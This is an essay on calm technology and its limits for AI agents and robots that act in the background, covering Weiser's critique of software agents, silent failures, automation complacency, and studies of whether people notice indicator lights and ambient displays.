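# Calm technology for AI and robots that work in the background, and its limits when they act on their own

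## What calm technology asks of a device

Calm technology is an approach to design that lets people stay informed by a device without having to watch it. Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown, researchers at the Xerox PARC laboratory, described it in December 1995, when pagers, email and the early web were already competing for people's attention. They wanted devices to stay in the background most of the time, where people could turn to them when something mattered. Designers have since applied the idea to phones, household appliances and robots, and lately to AI software that works on its own.

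*Designing Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1995) opens with the Dangling String, a work by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. It is an eight-foot plastic string that hangs from a small electric motor in a hallway ceiling. The motor is wired to a nearby Ethernet cable that carries the office's network traffic, and each bit of data makes it twitch. The string whirls with a characteristic noise when the network is busy and twitches every few seconds when it is quiet. People in many of the surrounding offices can see or hear it. It needs no screen or software, and its parts cost only a few dollars.

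At first people look at the string because it is odd. After a while they stop looking but still have a rough sense of how busy the network is. Weiser and Brown thought a traffic display on a screen would work less well because someone has to read and interpret the symbols. The string is an early ambient display, which is a light, sound, movement or object that conveys information without anyone having to read it.

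Even a quiet network makes the string twitch now and then, so a string that hangs completely still is a sign of trouble in either the network or the motor. Weiser and Brown don't mention this, and people in the hallway might not notice the stillness.

### Center and periphery

The center of attention is whatever a person is attending to. The periphery, in Weiser and Brown's words, is "what we are attuned to without attending to explicitly". In their example, a driver attends to the road, the radio or a passenger and gives no thought to the engine. But the driver notices immediately if the engine makes an unusual noise, and so must have been following the sound all along. Things in the periphery can therefore be important, and any of them may move to the center a moment later. A calm technology, on this definition, engages both the center and the periphery and moves easily between them.

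Weiser and Brown give two reasons why this should be calming. The first is that people can keep track of many more things in the periphery than they could if each had to take its turn at the center, because, they say, a large part of the brain handles peripheral sensing. They therefore claim that more information can make people calmer. For example, a video call gives people more to go on than a telephone call, since they pick up posture and facial expression without trying.

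The second reason matters more for machines that make mistakes. Weiser and Brown write that when people bring something from the periphery to the center, they "take control of it". Their example is a reader who feels tired and uncomfortable but does not know that awkward prose is the cause. Once the reader looks at how the sentences are built, they can find a better book or carry on knowing what the trouble is. The reader first has a vague sense that something is "not quite right", then looks more closely, then decides what to do. The driver who hears the engine change goes through the same steps. So calm as Weiser and Brown first defined it included noticing errors. A device that stayed out of the way while something went wrong would not have met their definition, however restful it was to live with.

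The engine is a favorable example because it makes a sound when it is healthy, and many of its faults change that sound. A slow oil leak does not, at least at first, so a driver who relies only on the noise will miss it. People can notice a fault in the periphery only if it changes what they see, hear or feel there. Weiser and Brown argue from everyday cases like these and report no experiments, so it remains unclear how reliably people notice such changes.

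### The office window and who is in charge

Weiser and Brown's other main example, an office window onto the hallway, involves no electronics. Through it, the person inside picks up small clues. People drifting past may mean that it is time for lunch or that a meeting is starting. Someone who sees the same face for the third time during a phone call may realize that they have forgotten an appointment, which is another error caught from the periphery. People in the hallway get clues too, such as a light that shows someone is working late.

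Weiser and Brown contrast this with an open-plan office, where desks have low partitions or none. A visitor who hovers beside an open desk is hard to ignore, because politeness requires a response. They conclude that the individual, not the environment, must be in charge of moving things between center and periphery. In discussing Internet Multicast, an early system for continuous video among many computers, they write that a properly designed tool "will offer, but not demand".

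This rule doesn't fit the engine example well, because a strange noise draws the driver's attention without the driver choosing to notice it, even at an inconvenient moment. And if a device may only offer information, its user can miss something urgent. Weiser and Brown do not resolve this. They concede that "not all technology need be calm", but their example is a video game, where the point is excitement, and they add nothing about danger.

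In 1995 Weiser and Brown called their thoughts "still incomplete and perhaps even a bit confused", while suggesting that calm technology might be the most important design problem of the next century. Their revised essay, *The Coming Age of Calm Technology* (Weiser and Brown, 1996), drops that admission. It ties the idea to ubiquitous computing, a future in which everyone would be surrounded by many computers, in walls, clothing and light switches. With so many computers around, they argue, designers must keep people "serene and in control". The revision keeps both reasons for calm and the rule about the individual, though it now refers to "partial control" over the information that passes through the window. Not every kind of helpful software combined serenity with control, and Weiser himself objected to software agents.

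### Amber Case's eight principles

Most designers who work with calm technology today know it through Amber Case, a designer and researcher who came across the PARC papers in 2007 while writing a thesis on smartphones. She began turning them into principles in 2010, according to the Calm Tech Institute's *Creating Calm Tech Experiences*, and published a book on them in 2015. Case (2016), in *We are not bad at technology*, a chapter of that book which her publisher later posted online, lists eight:

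1. Technology should require the smallest possible amount of attention. A glance at the light on a laptop's power cord is enough to learn whether the battery is charging.
2. It should inform and create calm. Someone who has ordered a car can pocket the phone until it buzzes.
3. It should make use of the periphery, as the fuel light on a dashboard does.
4. It should amplify the best of technology and the best of humanity, without making either imitate the other. An automatic faucet that works only when people hold their hands in one narrow spot gets this wrong.
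5. It can communicate, but doesn't need to speak. In the 1980s BMW and other carmakers sold cars that announced an open door in a human voice. Customers hated it, and BMW switched to a wordless tone the following year.
6. It should work even when it fails. A stopped escalator is still a staircase.
7. The right amount of technology is the minimum needed to solve the problem. For most people a light switch beats a remote control that takes four steps.
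8. It should respect social norms. Google Glass, a camera and display worn on the face, had no recording light, so people near it tended to assume that the wearer was filming them.

Case does not treat these as strict rules, and she adds an exception that Weiser and Brown did not include: a fire alarm should get everyone's full attention when there is a fire.

Much of this is faithful to the 1995 essay, but Case's first priority is that a device require as little attention as possible. Weiser and Brown also wanted less strain at the center of attention, but they didn't ask for the minimum, and they praised designs that bring more detail into the periphery. Case also gives a different source of calm, which "comes from knowing that you will be alerted" when something needs attention. This relies on the device to detect a fault and raise an alert, whereas the driver who hears a strange noise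 in the car notices the fault without one. Until the device raises an alert, the user takes silence to mean that all is well.

Her teakettle example shows when this works. A person can fill the kettle, forget about it and come back when it whistles. This is safe because the steam from the boiling water also blows the whistle, so the kettle can hardly boil without whistling. Few systems link the event and the alert so tightly. A device that has to determine whether something is wrong can miss a problem and give no alert.

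Case still provides for taking control under her sixth principle, where she recommends an off switch, a simpler fallback mode, and more than one way to do crucial tasks. But these are remedies for failures the user already knows about. Under its third principle, the current list from the Calm Tech Institute, which Case founded, keeps Weiser and Brown's line about moving from periphery to center and back. It also keeps their first reason, that the periphery informs without overburdening, but omits their second, that people take control of a thing by bringing it to the center. This is also the version with commercial weight, because the institute certifies products against an 81-point evaluation. In a June 2026 announcement, the maker of a breathing-exercise lamp described it as one of the first 100 products to pass (TMCnet, 2026).

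### When the device acts

The string, the window and the fuel light give people information and leave them to act on it. A thermostat that changes its own schedule takes the action itself, so it can act wrongly. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose and carry out actions without a command for each one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers decide how much autonomy to allow a system, separately from how capable it is. An agent is software that receives a goal and takes a series of actions to reach it. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a good deal if it runs all day unsupervised.

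*Equanimity in HRI* (Sienkiewicz and Indurkhya, 2026) applies Case's principles of calm technology to household robots. *Calm Agent* (Jin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) takes the center and periphery of attention as a starting point for AI agents. It notes that this is harder with agents because what a user needs to see depends on the goal and can change as the work proceeds.

Visible failures in such systems, such as a stopped robot or a failed software test, are hard for the user to overlook. Silent failures give the user no signal that anything is wrong. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes one from a personal-assistant system that Wu built and ran. A logging bug saved a web error page where the system expected news. The language model that read it then wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the user received this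 as a routine digest. Wu documented 22 silent incidents in about eight weeks. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and roughly 70% were caught because a person was reading the output. That share is partly a result of how he chose the cases, since he included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed for a time.

It is harder to establish how common silent failures are. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had an AI model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and classed 79% of the failures as invisible. When newer models answered a sample of the same requests, the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, though most of the remaining failures were still invisible. But "invisible" is a broader term than "silent", because it covers any failure where the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The most common pattern was that the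 user left, and some of those users may have noticed the mistake.

Automation complacency, the decline in checking that follows when an automatic system has been reliable, makes errors harder to catch. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the studies and concluded that it arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not cure it. This is a problem for calm design, because Case asks for conditions close to those in which people check less. She wants technology so reliable that people spend no thought on its basic functioning, and she wants it to serve people who are busy with something else.

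People respond less to alerts when there are too many of them, an effect called alarm fatigue, so adding more alerts is not an easy solution. The best-known cases are in hospitals. Devices in adult intensive care units sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026), and more than 80% of alarms require no clinical action. Staff grow used to the noise and may respond late or not at all.

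Oversight of a system that acts in the background therefore takes more than an alert. The user has to notice when the system needs a closer look, judge what it did, and be able to stop or correct it. A user may manage some of these but not others. In 2014 a faulty update to Philips Hue, a system of app-controlled light bulbs, left homes lit at full brightness, which was impossible to miss. Case recounts that the wall switch would have turned the lights off, but many owners were so used to the app that they did not realize it. A reader of Wu's invented news digest could discard it in a second but had no obvious reason to doubt it. The user also has to notice an error in time to correct it. A user can reset a badly chosen room temperature an hour later, but cannot take back an email sent to the wrong person.

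## The pilot's assistant: Weiser's argument against software agents

Weiser argued against software agents three years before he and Brown wrote about calm. In October 1992 he spoke at an MIT Media Lab event on interface agents, programs that would act as a personal assistant between a person and a computer. In *Open House*, Weiser (1996) recalled arguing there with Nicholas Negroponte, the lab's director, in front of 700 people. An actor dressed as a butler introduced the speakers and made snide remarks. Weiser found him fun up to a point, but also "distracting and intrusive".

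In the slides for his talk *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?*, Weiser (1992) quoted a description of a well-trained English butler who knows his employer's habits, friends and goals. The butler stood for the ideal agent, which people would talk to and which would watch them and learn what they needed. Weiser presented ubiquitous computing as the opposite approach.

### Two ways to avoid a collision

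Weiser's main example was a computer that helps a pilot fly. One option is an agent that works like a co-pilot. It monitors the plane and its surroundings, offers advice, answers questions, and calls out "collision, collision, go right and down" if another aircraft comes too close. Weiser preferred what he called a simpler, better airplane. Its designers would arrange the controls, displays, windows and seats so that the pilot always had a sense of the surrounding airspace, as people do of the room they are in, though no single part of the cockpit would be an expert on flying. The pilot would then be no more likely to hit another plane than to walk into a wall.

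In a July 1993 article in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, Weiser compared the same choice to lifting a heavy object. A person can call a strong assistant or become strong enough to lift the object without effort. He preferred the second but wrote that there are times when both are good.

Airliners ended up with both of Weiser's cockpit options. Wagner (2026) explained in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation for the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that certain commercial aircraft have had to carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS II since 1993. Its display shows nearby aircraft as symbols, which gives pilots some of the background awareness Weiser wanted. The system also gives spoken alerts. A traffic advisory warns of a possible threat, and pilots are instructed not to maneuver on that alone. A resolution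 advisory is very close to Weiser's shouting co-pilot, since it commands a climb or descent and pilots are trained to obey it immediately.

The crash Wagner was discussing happened near Reagan Washington National Airport on January 29, 2025, when an airliner and an Army helicopter collided, killing 67 people. The airliner's crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision. They received no command because TCAS II gives none below 900 feet during a descent, a limit meant to reduce nuisance alerts. The NTSB (2026) simulated newer equipment and found that the crew would have heard warnings 59 and 35 seconds before the collision, with the helicopter's direction and distance. A simulation can't show what they would have done with the extra time. But the board recommended a traffic display with audible alerts, so it did not think a display alone was enough, even for pilots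 at the controls.

### The four myths

Weiser traced the appeal of agents to four "myths":

1. Voice recognition is important. Weiser thought it might help a little, sometimes. What people could say to a computer was no different from what they could type.
2. People know what they want, and a smart assistant could help them get it. Weiser thought that people muddle through, take opportunities as they arise and never do exactly the same thing twice.
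3. People interface with the world. Weiser replied that people live in the world and form a whole with it, so the word "interface" names a boundary that isn't there. He asked whether marriage is a "spousal interface problem".
4. Hierarchy is helpful. Weiser thought that good leaders understand, coach and enable people instead of commanding them. Presidents, he noted, have little control over the bureaucracy.

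Of Weiser's arguments, his doubts about voice have held up least well. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) wrote that he would start to believe in voice computers, for limited uses, once he could email his computer and have it work out what he meant, which software now does.

Weiser's point that people don't know what they want has held up better, and it matters more when the agent acts. Someone who discovers what they want along the way may give the agent an early version of the goal, and the agent may then do the wrong task well. His remark about presidents comes close to the problem of oversight, since a president gives orders and often can't see how they are carried out. He used it to argue against commanding computers and did not ask how a president might find out that an order had gone wrong.

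### Good tools and good butlers

Weiser's broader complaint was that an agent "keeps the computer in the foreground". In *The World is Not a Desktop* he stated the opposite as a rule: "A good tool is an invisible tool." He meant that the tool does not intrude on a person's consciousness. People who wear eyeglasses look at the world, not the glasses, and a blind man tapping a cane feels the street. An agent, as he understood it, was supposed to be like a human being, "only more obedient". He distrusted this because even two people need a lot of time and attention to become a smoothly running team, so a computer that someone has to talk to and command is too much the center of attention.

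Weiser's objection is to agents that demand attention, and he knew that some agents might not demand it. Near the end of the 1992 talk, he listed problems with his own position. The first was that a good butler is also invisible. He added that people want a personal butler, "not just a better life", and that ubiquitous computing is harder because it requires rethinking whole systems.

On his last slide he divided the disagreement into two questions. One is whether people should deal with the computer explicitly or hardly notice it. The other is whether expertise should be in one place, as it is in an assistant, or spread throughout the surroundings. A good butler has all the expertise and still goes unnoticed, so the complaint that assistants occupy the foreground does not apply to him. In *Building Invisible Interfaces*, the slides for a later talk, Weiser (1994) wrote that the assistant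 ideal "misplaces trust". That could be the start of a better objection to a quiet butler, but he did not develop it there.

Weiser also conceded that an agent is the better model for some jobs, including filtering information and controlling access to a person. This concession is larger than it seems, because the user is unlikely to notice if a filter discards an important message or an agent turns away an urgent caller.

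In the 1992 slides, Weiser also takes two positions on whether a computer should wait for instructions. He complains that an assistant does not go far enough, and calls for an "intuitive or anticipatory computer, that needs no commands", but he also sums up ubiquitous computing with the motto "when I want your help I'll ask for it". A computer that anticipates a need may have to act before anyone asks. Perhaps he was thinking of the body, since he wanted computers to be an extension of it and people don't give commands to their own hands. That would explain why the computer needs no commands, but not how it could be anticipatory, because a hand does not guess what its owner wants.

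*Open House* describes both kinds of computer. In one example, an alarm picks urgent music when there is an important early meeting. The sleeper may know the meeting will be easy, and the music "offers a point of view, nothing more". Weiser also imagined light switches that save energy when nobody is in the room. If such a switch wrongly registers a room as empty, it leaves someone in the dark.

### Copilots and head-up displays

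The dispute continued through the 1990s, including in a debate between Shneiderman and Maes (1997) over agents and direct manipulation, in which people operate the objects on a screen themselves. The dispute returned when companies began to sell AI assistants as "copilots". Litt (2025), in *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*, called Weiser's talk one of the best critiques of modern AI design. A few months later, the writer Robin Sloan (2025), in *Eyeballs, not assistants*, praised one of Weiser's slides as clearer than every pitch for AI agents put together.

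Geoffrey Litt, a software designer, proposes the head-up display (HUD) as the alternative to the copilot. In a plane, this is a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight that overlays information such as the horizon and altitude, without the pilot having to talk to it. Litt's everyday example is spellcheck, which underlines a misspelled word in red and leaves the writer to deal with it. When one of his own programs had a bug, he used AI to build a display of how the program ran instead of asking an agent to fix the bug. The display let him spot problems he hadn't been looking for.

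Spellcheck can fail silently too. A basic spellchecker doesn't underline "form" when the writer meant "from", and a writer who trusts it may not reread the sentence. But the writer is still writing the text and can see all of it.

Litt thinks it might make sense to delegate routine, predictable work. Pilots leave straight and level flight to an autopilot, he writes, but a pilot who has hit a flock of birds and must land in the Hudson River takes manual control and needs excellent instruments. In *Code like a surgeon*, Litt (2025) divides his own work in a similar way. He lets agents work in the background for hours, even overnight, on documentation and on bugs with a clear specification. For his main design work, he wants quick feedback and good visibility, and he still writes much of the code by hand.

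One reply to Litt, *There's something in the water* (2025), objects that pilots have replaced the terms "pilot" and "copilot" with "flying pilot" and "pilot not flying," and that both have active duties. The post expresses hope for AI that works as this kind of partner and catches mistakes, but does not explain how.

In Litt's example, the birds make it obvious that the routine part of the flight is over, but a fault that develops more slowly may not be obvious to anyone, and an autopilot can mask it.

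### When the autopilot does the flying

Norman's *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) described two such flights three years before Weiser's talk. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot corrected for the pull to the right until it could correct no further. By then the crew had no time to find the cause, and the plane rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they regained control. On the other flight, the plane was losing fuel from one wing, and the autopilot compensated for the imbalance. The second officer noticed an odd fuel reading and told the captain, who only then saw that the control wheel had turned to one side.

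The wheel is a problem for Weiser's approach because it was a kind of ambient display, and the crew did not notice it. The autopilot moved the same controls that the pilots used, so the wheel's position showed how much the autopilot was compensating. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, later took part in an informal repeat of the fuel leak in a NASA flight simulator. The second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the accident report. This was only one trial, but it is a reason to doubt that people will notice a cue just because it is in view.

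Norman asked what would have happened if the first officer had been flying by hand. He thought the first officer would have mentioned having to correct more and more, and would have wondered aloud why. Norman wanted automatic systems to give people similar updates that were "informative, yet nonintrusive". He admitted that nobody yet knew how to do this, and that existing attempts tended to irritate people as much as inform them. His remedy is closer to the co-pilot that Weiser rejected than to Weiser's better airplane. Once the autopilot is flying, the crew need to know what it is doing as well as where the plane is.

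### Invisible tools and unseen actors

"Invisible" has two meanings in this argument. It can describe a tool, such as a pair of eyeglasses, that people look through while they do something themselves. An actor, such as a good butler, an autopilot or an agent that runs overnight, is invisible in the sense that it works for people unseen while they attend to other things.

Takayama (2011) gives two examples in *Perspectives on agency*, a study of how people perceive agency in robots and other things. An expert surgeon who operates through a remote-controlled robot feels the robot as part of himself. A discreet service worker may seem like a tool at the time, but on reflection the customer knows the worker is a person acting independently.

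People are more likely to notice when a tool fails than when an agent does. Weiser noted in 1994 that a broken or dull pencil draws attention to itself. The writer notices because they are trying to write with it. But if a butler posts a letter to the wrong address, nothing that evening alerts his employer to the mistake. An invisible tool can also fail silently, for example when a head-up display shows the wrong altitude, but the pilot is flying the plane and may notice that something is wrong.

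Weiser made a good case for displays that support people in doing things themselves, but he did not explain in the 1992 talk how people should stay aware of a system that acts for them. His colleague Rich Gold worried about such systems. *The motivations of ubiquitous computing* (Takayama, 2017) reports that Gold asked how smart a bed would have to be before people were afraid to go to bed at night.

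Litt has since offered an answer for his own work that differs from a HUD. In *Understanding is the new bottleneck*, Litt (2026) recalls that the AI model Claude wrote a script to move his website to a new framework, and that he could say only that it looked about right. So he had Claude build a control panel that let him carry out the move himself, step by step, with the old and new sites side by side. For other changes, an agent writes him an explanation and a five-question quiz, and he doesn't send the code to anyone until he can pass. He calls the quiz a "speed regulator", because agents can easily work faster than people can understand. Both the control panel and the quiz require deliberate study at the center of his attention. His main reason for this effort is to keep contributing ideas, since he expects agents to get better at checking their own work.

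In his 1994 slides, Weiser did ask how to keep the user "in the loop" in one small case, a computer that continuously slows its own processor to save the battery. He suggested a miles-per-gallon meter and black smoke from a tailpipe, each followed by a question mark.

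## Indicator lights and ambient displays: whether people notice them

The small light beside a laptop's webcam is a very calm signal. It comes on when the camera is recording and requires no response from the user. If it comes on when the user hasn't started a call, something is wrong, and the light may be the only sign of it. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues tested whether people notice the light, because criminals were using hijacked webcams to blackmail people with videos of them undressed.

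### The webcam experiment

The researchers told 98 participants that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant sat at a laptop with a blue light next to the camera and spent 10 to 15 minutes reading a passage, writing an essay, playing a number game or watching a talk. At a random moment after the first five minutes, the webcam recorded for ten seconds. Participants then took a short test on paper in front of the same laptop, and the webcam recorded for another ten seconds.

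In an exit survey, the researchers first asked participants whether anything unexpected had happened, then gave them a list of possible events, including the light and several things that had not occurred. In a later experiment, 81 new participants watched the talk and then took the paper test. For 44 of them, a translucent red camera symbol also filled the screen and blinked for three seconds, then shrank into a corner and blinked for seven more.

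| Signal | Task | Mentioned it unprompted | Picked it from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue light (98 people) | Computer | 27.6% | 44.9% |
| Blue light (98 people) | Paper | 0% | 5.1% |
| Blue light, second experiment (37 people) | Computer | 16.2% | 40.5% |
| Blue light, second experiment (37 people) | Paper | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| Blue light and red symbol (44 people) | Computer | 65.9% | 93.2% |
| Blue light and red symbol (44 people) | Paper | 40.9% | 59.1% |

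A list can prompt people to claim they saw something, but the webcam's recordings support the higher figures. In the first experiment, 49% of participants looked at the camera while it recorded them at the computer, and 4% did during the paper test. So at most about half noticed the light while facing the screen, and hardly anyone did while working on paper in front of it.

Everyone who looked up from the computer task did so within four seconds, most of them immediately. The change in the light seems to be what catches the eye, so a person who misses the moment it comes on may not notice it later either. The recordings lasted only ten seconds, which is too short to establish whether this is true.

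Far more people noticed the red symbol than the blue light alone, but it did not help more of them understand that the webcam was recording. Of the people who saw the symbol during the computer task, 25% reported that the webcam had started recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the blue light, a difference that could be due to chance. Some remembered just "a few red arrows or shapes". It is unclear whether the symbol's size, color or movement made more people notice it. In a pilot test, making the blue light blink once every two seconds brought no significant improvement.

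A person who notices the light and knows what it means still has to decide that something is wrong. In a separate survey of 492 webcam owners, 19 had seen their light come on when they weren't using the camera. Eighteen of them put it down to normal behavior or human error, and some may have been right. Only one reported an attack, in which ransomware turned on the camera to frighten the owner into paying.

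These results apply only when the light works. Portnoff and colleagues cite an attack on older Mac laptops that recorded video with the light off. They also point out that an intruder can watch the victim and wait until nobody is at the computer.

### Recording lights on glasses

Case criticized Google Glass for having no recording light. Newer camera glasses such as Ray-Ban Meta have one, but the person who needs to notice it is a passer-by, not the owner. The passer-by may be some distance away, may never have heard of the product and can't turn the camera off.

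Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed 525 people in China, some as current or potential wearers and others as bystanders. Only 41% of the bystanders and 35% of the wearers thought the lights were sufficient. Around 40% of each group said the lights were too small and easily overlooked, and similar numbers said the lights meant nothing to people who didn't know the product. Many also objected that bright surroundings hide the light or that a wearer can cover it. All the respondents had just seen photographs of the light's position and an explanation of its meaning, so they knew more than most people on the street.

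Reports from users are similar. In *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos about these devices, users of the Ray-Ban Meta glasses said the recording light was hard to notice by day and easier to see at night. Many bystanders did not know what the light meant, because they associated recording with a blinking red light. One user liked how "sneaky" the glasses were, because a fiancée who disliked being photographed with a phone didn't notice them.

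Bystanders can tell when someone is taking a picture with a phone, because the person has to hold it up. *VueBuds* (2026), which describes earbuds with built-in cameras, cites earlier evidence that bystanders don't recognize a discreet button tap on a pair of glasses as the start of a recording. The indicator light on a wearable camera therefore has to replace the cue of the raised phone.

None of this evidence shows how many bystanders notice the light. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research review, makes this point about a diary study in which 15 wearers said glare, distance and crowds hid the light. But passers-by probably wouldn't do better than the people in the webcam experiment, who sat directly in front of the light.

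In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the most popular addition was a sound, which 72% of bystanders and 59% of wearers supported. A sound reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but it also interrupts everyone nearby. From follow-up interviews, the researchers concluded that signals that inform bystanders also disrupt the social situation.

### From ignorable to demanding

There are steps between a faint light and a symbol that fills the screen. Matthews, Dey and colleagues (2004), in *A toolkit for managing user attention in peripheral displays*, gave designers a way to grade them. Their software assigns each piece of information a notification level according to its importance:

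- **Change blind:** the display updates so unobtrusively that people don't notice the change itself, though they can see the new state when they look.
- **Make aware:** the change is noticeable but doesn't pull people away from what they are doing.
- **Interrupt:** the change draws attention away from the current task.
- **Demand action:** the signal calls for a response.

The webcam's blue light is meant to make people aware that the camera is on, but it often fails to. The red symbol interrupts them. A message that paused the video until the user allowed or blocked the camera would require the user to act.

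The toolkit also handles abstraction and transitions. Abstraction means simplifying information until people can take it in at a glance. For example, notes on the toolkit by the EQUIS Lab, a research group at Queen's University in Canada, describe a motion monitor that replaces live video with a color showing how much activity there is. A transition is the way the display changes when new information arrives. A slow fade and a sudden flash to the same color can attract very different amounts of attention.

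This scheme lets a display stay quiet most of the time and still become insistent, much as Weiser and Brown wanted. But the designer must write rules for how important each event is, and those rules can raise the level only for problems the software detects. The invented "platform crisis" in Wu's news digest would have arrived at whatever level the designer chose for routine news.

*A Design Space for Peripheral Interaction* (Wu and Yang, 2026) maps 188 studies by how much attention the designs demand and where people encounter them. The studies are spread very unevenly, and most cover designs that stay in the background.

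### Why people miss a rare fault

A model from aviation psychology helps explain why people overlook a signal even when it matters to them. Christopher Wickens and colleagues developed it in 2001 to predict where pilots look. It is called SEEV, after its four parts: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates people at work. They state it as:

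P(AOI) = s·S − ef·EF + ex·EX + v·V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person attends to an "area of interest", such as a dial or a window. The capital letters stand for properties of the display and its surroundings, and the lower-case letters are weights for how strongly each property influences attention.

Salience (S) is how much an event stands out. Gore and colleagues score it from 1, for a change that doesn't increase brightness, to 4, for flashing. Effort (EF) is the angle between the area and the point where the person is looking, divided by 90 degrees and capped at 1. It is the only one of the four that makes the person less likely to look there. Expectancy (EX) runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how often the information in the area changes. Value (V) combines the importance of the person's tasks with how relevant the area is to each.

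Suppose someone is writing at a computer, and a backup drive sits on a shelf 45 degrees to one side. Its small lamp turns from green to amber if the backups fail, which almost never happens. The writer cares more about the backups than about the text, so the lamp has a value of 0.6 and the screen 0.4. The weights in this example are 1 for effort, expectancy and value, and 0.25 for salience, so that no part can contribute more than 1. When the lamp turns amber, its score is:

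(0.25 × 1) − (1 × 0.5) + (1 × 0) + (1 × 0.6) = 0.35

The screen changes constantly and the writer is already looking at it, so it scores 1.4.

| Area | Salience × 0.25 | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Lamp, still green | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Lamp, amber | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Lamp, flashing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
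| Lamp, flashing beside the text | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

These scores can exceed 1, so they are not probabilities, but they are useful for comparing areas. The amber lamp scores far lower than the text, and it would still score lower, 0.75 to 1, if the writer cared only about the backups. In this example, the lamp scores higher only if it flashes right next to the text, which means it is no longer a calm display.

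The result depends partly on the weights. Gore and colleagues allow salience to outweigh everything else, because a strong alert can do that. With a salience weight of 1, the flashing lamp on the shelf would win easily, with a score of 4.1. The amber lamp would still lose, 1.1 to 1.4.

Researchers combine the four parts in different ways. In *Assessment of the SEEV Model to Predict Attention Allocation at Intersections*, Cassavaugh, Bos and colleagues multiply salience, expectancy and value, then subtract effort. If expectancy is zero, the product is zero, however high the value. In the additive version, high value can at least partly make up for low expectancy.

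Their experiment also gives a reason not to take such scores too literally. They tracked the eyes of eight experienced drivers in a simulator. With the view divided into three broad areas (the road ahead, the dashboard and everything else), the model explained 75% of the variation in where drivers looked. For individual vehicles, lights and signs at intersections, it explained about 3%, no better than a version with random values. The test was partial because the researchers left out effort, treated everything as equally salient and included no hazards. But a lamp is also a single small object, so the example explains why people might miss it but doesn't predict how often they will.

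The webcam results fit the model reasonably well. The light sits just above the screen, so someone using the computer can see it with little effort, but someone working on paper has to look up. The red symbol was much more salient than the light and appeared where people were already looking.

### Testing displays in everyday use

Designers of ambient displays have mostly asked questions other than whether people notice them. Jennifer Mankoff and colleagues argued that early evaluations relied too much on observing people who lived or worked with a display, which was slow and expensive. They proposed adapting heuristic evaluation, in which reviewers check a design against rules of thumb. This can expose a confusing display before anyone builds it. But reviewers focus their attention on the display, so their reviews can't show whether a busy person would notice it.

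Saskia Bakker and her colleagues argue for longer trials because an activity usually has to become a habit before it can move to the periphery of attention. *Peripheral Interaction*, by Bakker, van den Hoven and Eggen, describes three designs they tried with primary school teachers, who have to keep track of a lot at once.

CawClock was a wall clock on which a teacher could mark a period of time with a colored animal token. The matching animal sounds played in the background until the period ended, and more animals joined in as time ran out. A teacher used it on six days over two weeks. She could easily hear which period was in progress without focusing on the sounds, but she had to look at the clock to see how much time was left. The researchers thought the sound design might be at fault, or that two weeks might be too short to learn it.

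A later design, FireFlies, put a colored light on each child's desk and played nature sounds to match the colors in use. The teacher set the lights from a small device clipped to her clothes. *Evaluating peripheral interaction design* reports on its use by six teachers in four classrooms for six weeks, based on interviews and video. Bakker and colleagues write that teachers used it peripherally in the fifth and sixth weeks, but that there was no clear increase in peripheral use over time. The sounds distracted children when the message was for somebody else.

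Trials like these can show whether a display becomes part of a routine. They are poorly suited to measuring whether people catch rare faults, because a rare fault may not occur even once in six weeks. The webcam experiment did stage a rare event, but with people who had only just sat down at an unfamiliar laptop. Someone who has lived with a lamp for a year may know its meaning better but look at it less.

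### Where peripheral signals work

Two designs from 2026 had better results, and both gave people information they were expecting. *Non-urgent Messages Do Not Jump into My Headset Suddenly!* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied calm technology to mixed reality, in which a headset adds virtual objects to a view of the real world. Current headsets tend to show every message in the same central place. The new system showed non-urgent messages as icons far enough to the left that users had to turn their heads to see them. Moderately urgent messages followed the user's hand, and very urgent ones drifted from the left into the center over two seconds.

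Eighteen people tried both arrangements in a virtual-reality simulation while collecting balls in a maze, counting and reading. They reported less mental effort, time pressure and frustration with the new system, and the researchers found that awareness of notifications was comparable. Thirteen preferred the new system. Three worried about missing something important, and two of them preferred the old system for that reason.

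Participants thought the system sometimes misjudged urgency. The researchers added the share of non-urgent messages it made too prominent to the share of urgent ones it hid. In their statistical model, people became more likely to prefer the old system once this sum passed about 0.56, for example if the system got 28% of each kind wrong. That is a generous allowance for error, but the participants had nothing to lose because the messages were not really meant for them. The researchers took most of the messages from an existing collection of texts and added senders such as "Boss". They note that they did not study the effects of missing an urgent message in real life. The sum also gives equal weight to hiding urgent messages and making non-urgent ones too prominent.

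Messages arrived every 20 to 30 seconds, so participants had good reason to keep checking for them (high expectancy, in SEEV's terms). A warning that the headset showed in the same place only once a year would be much harder to notice.

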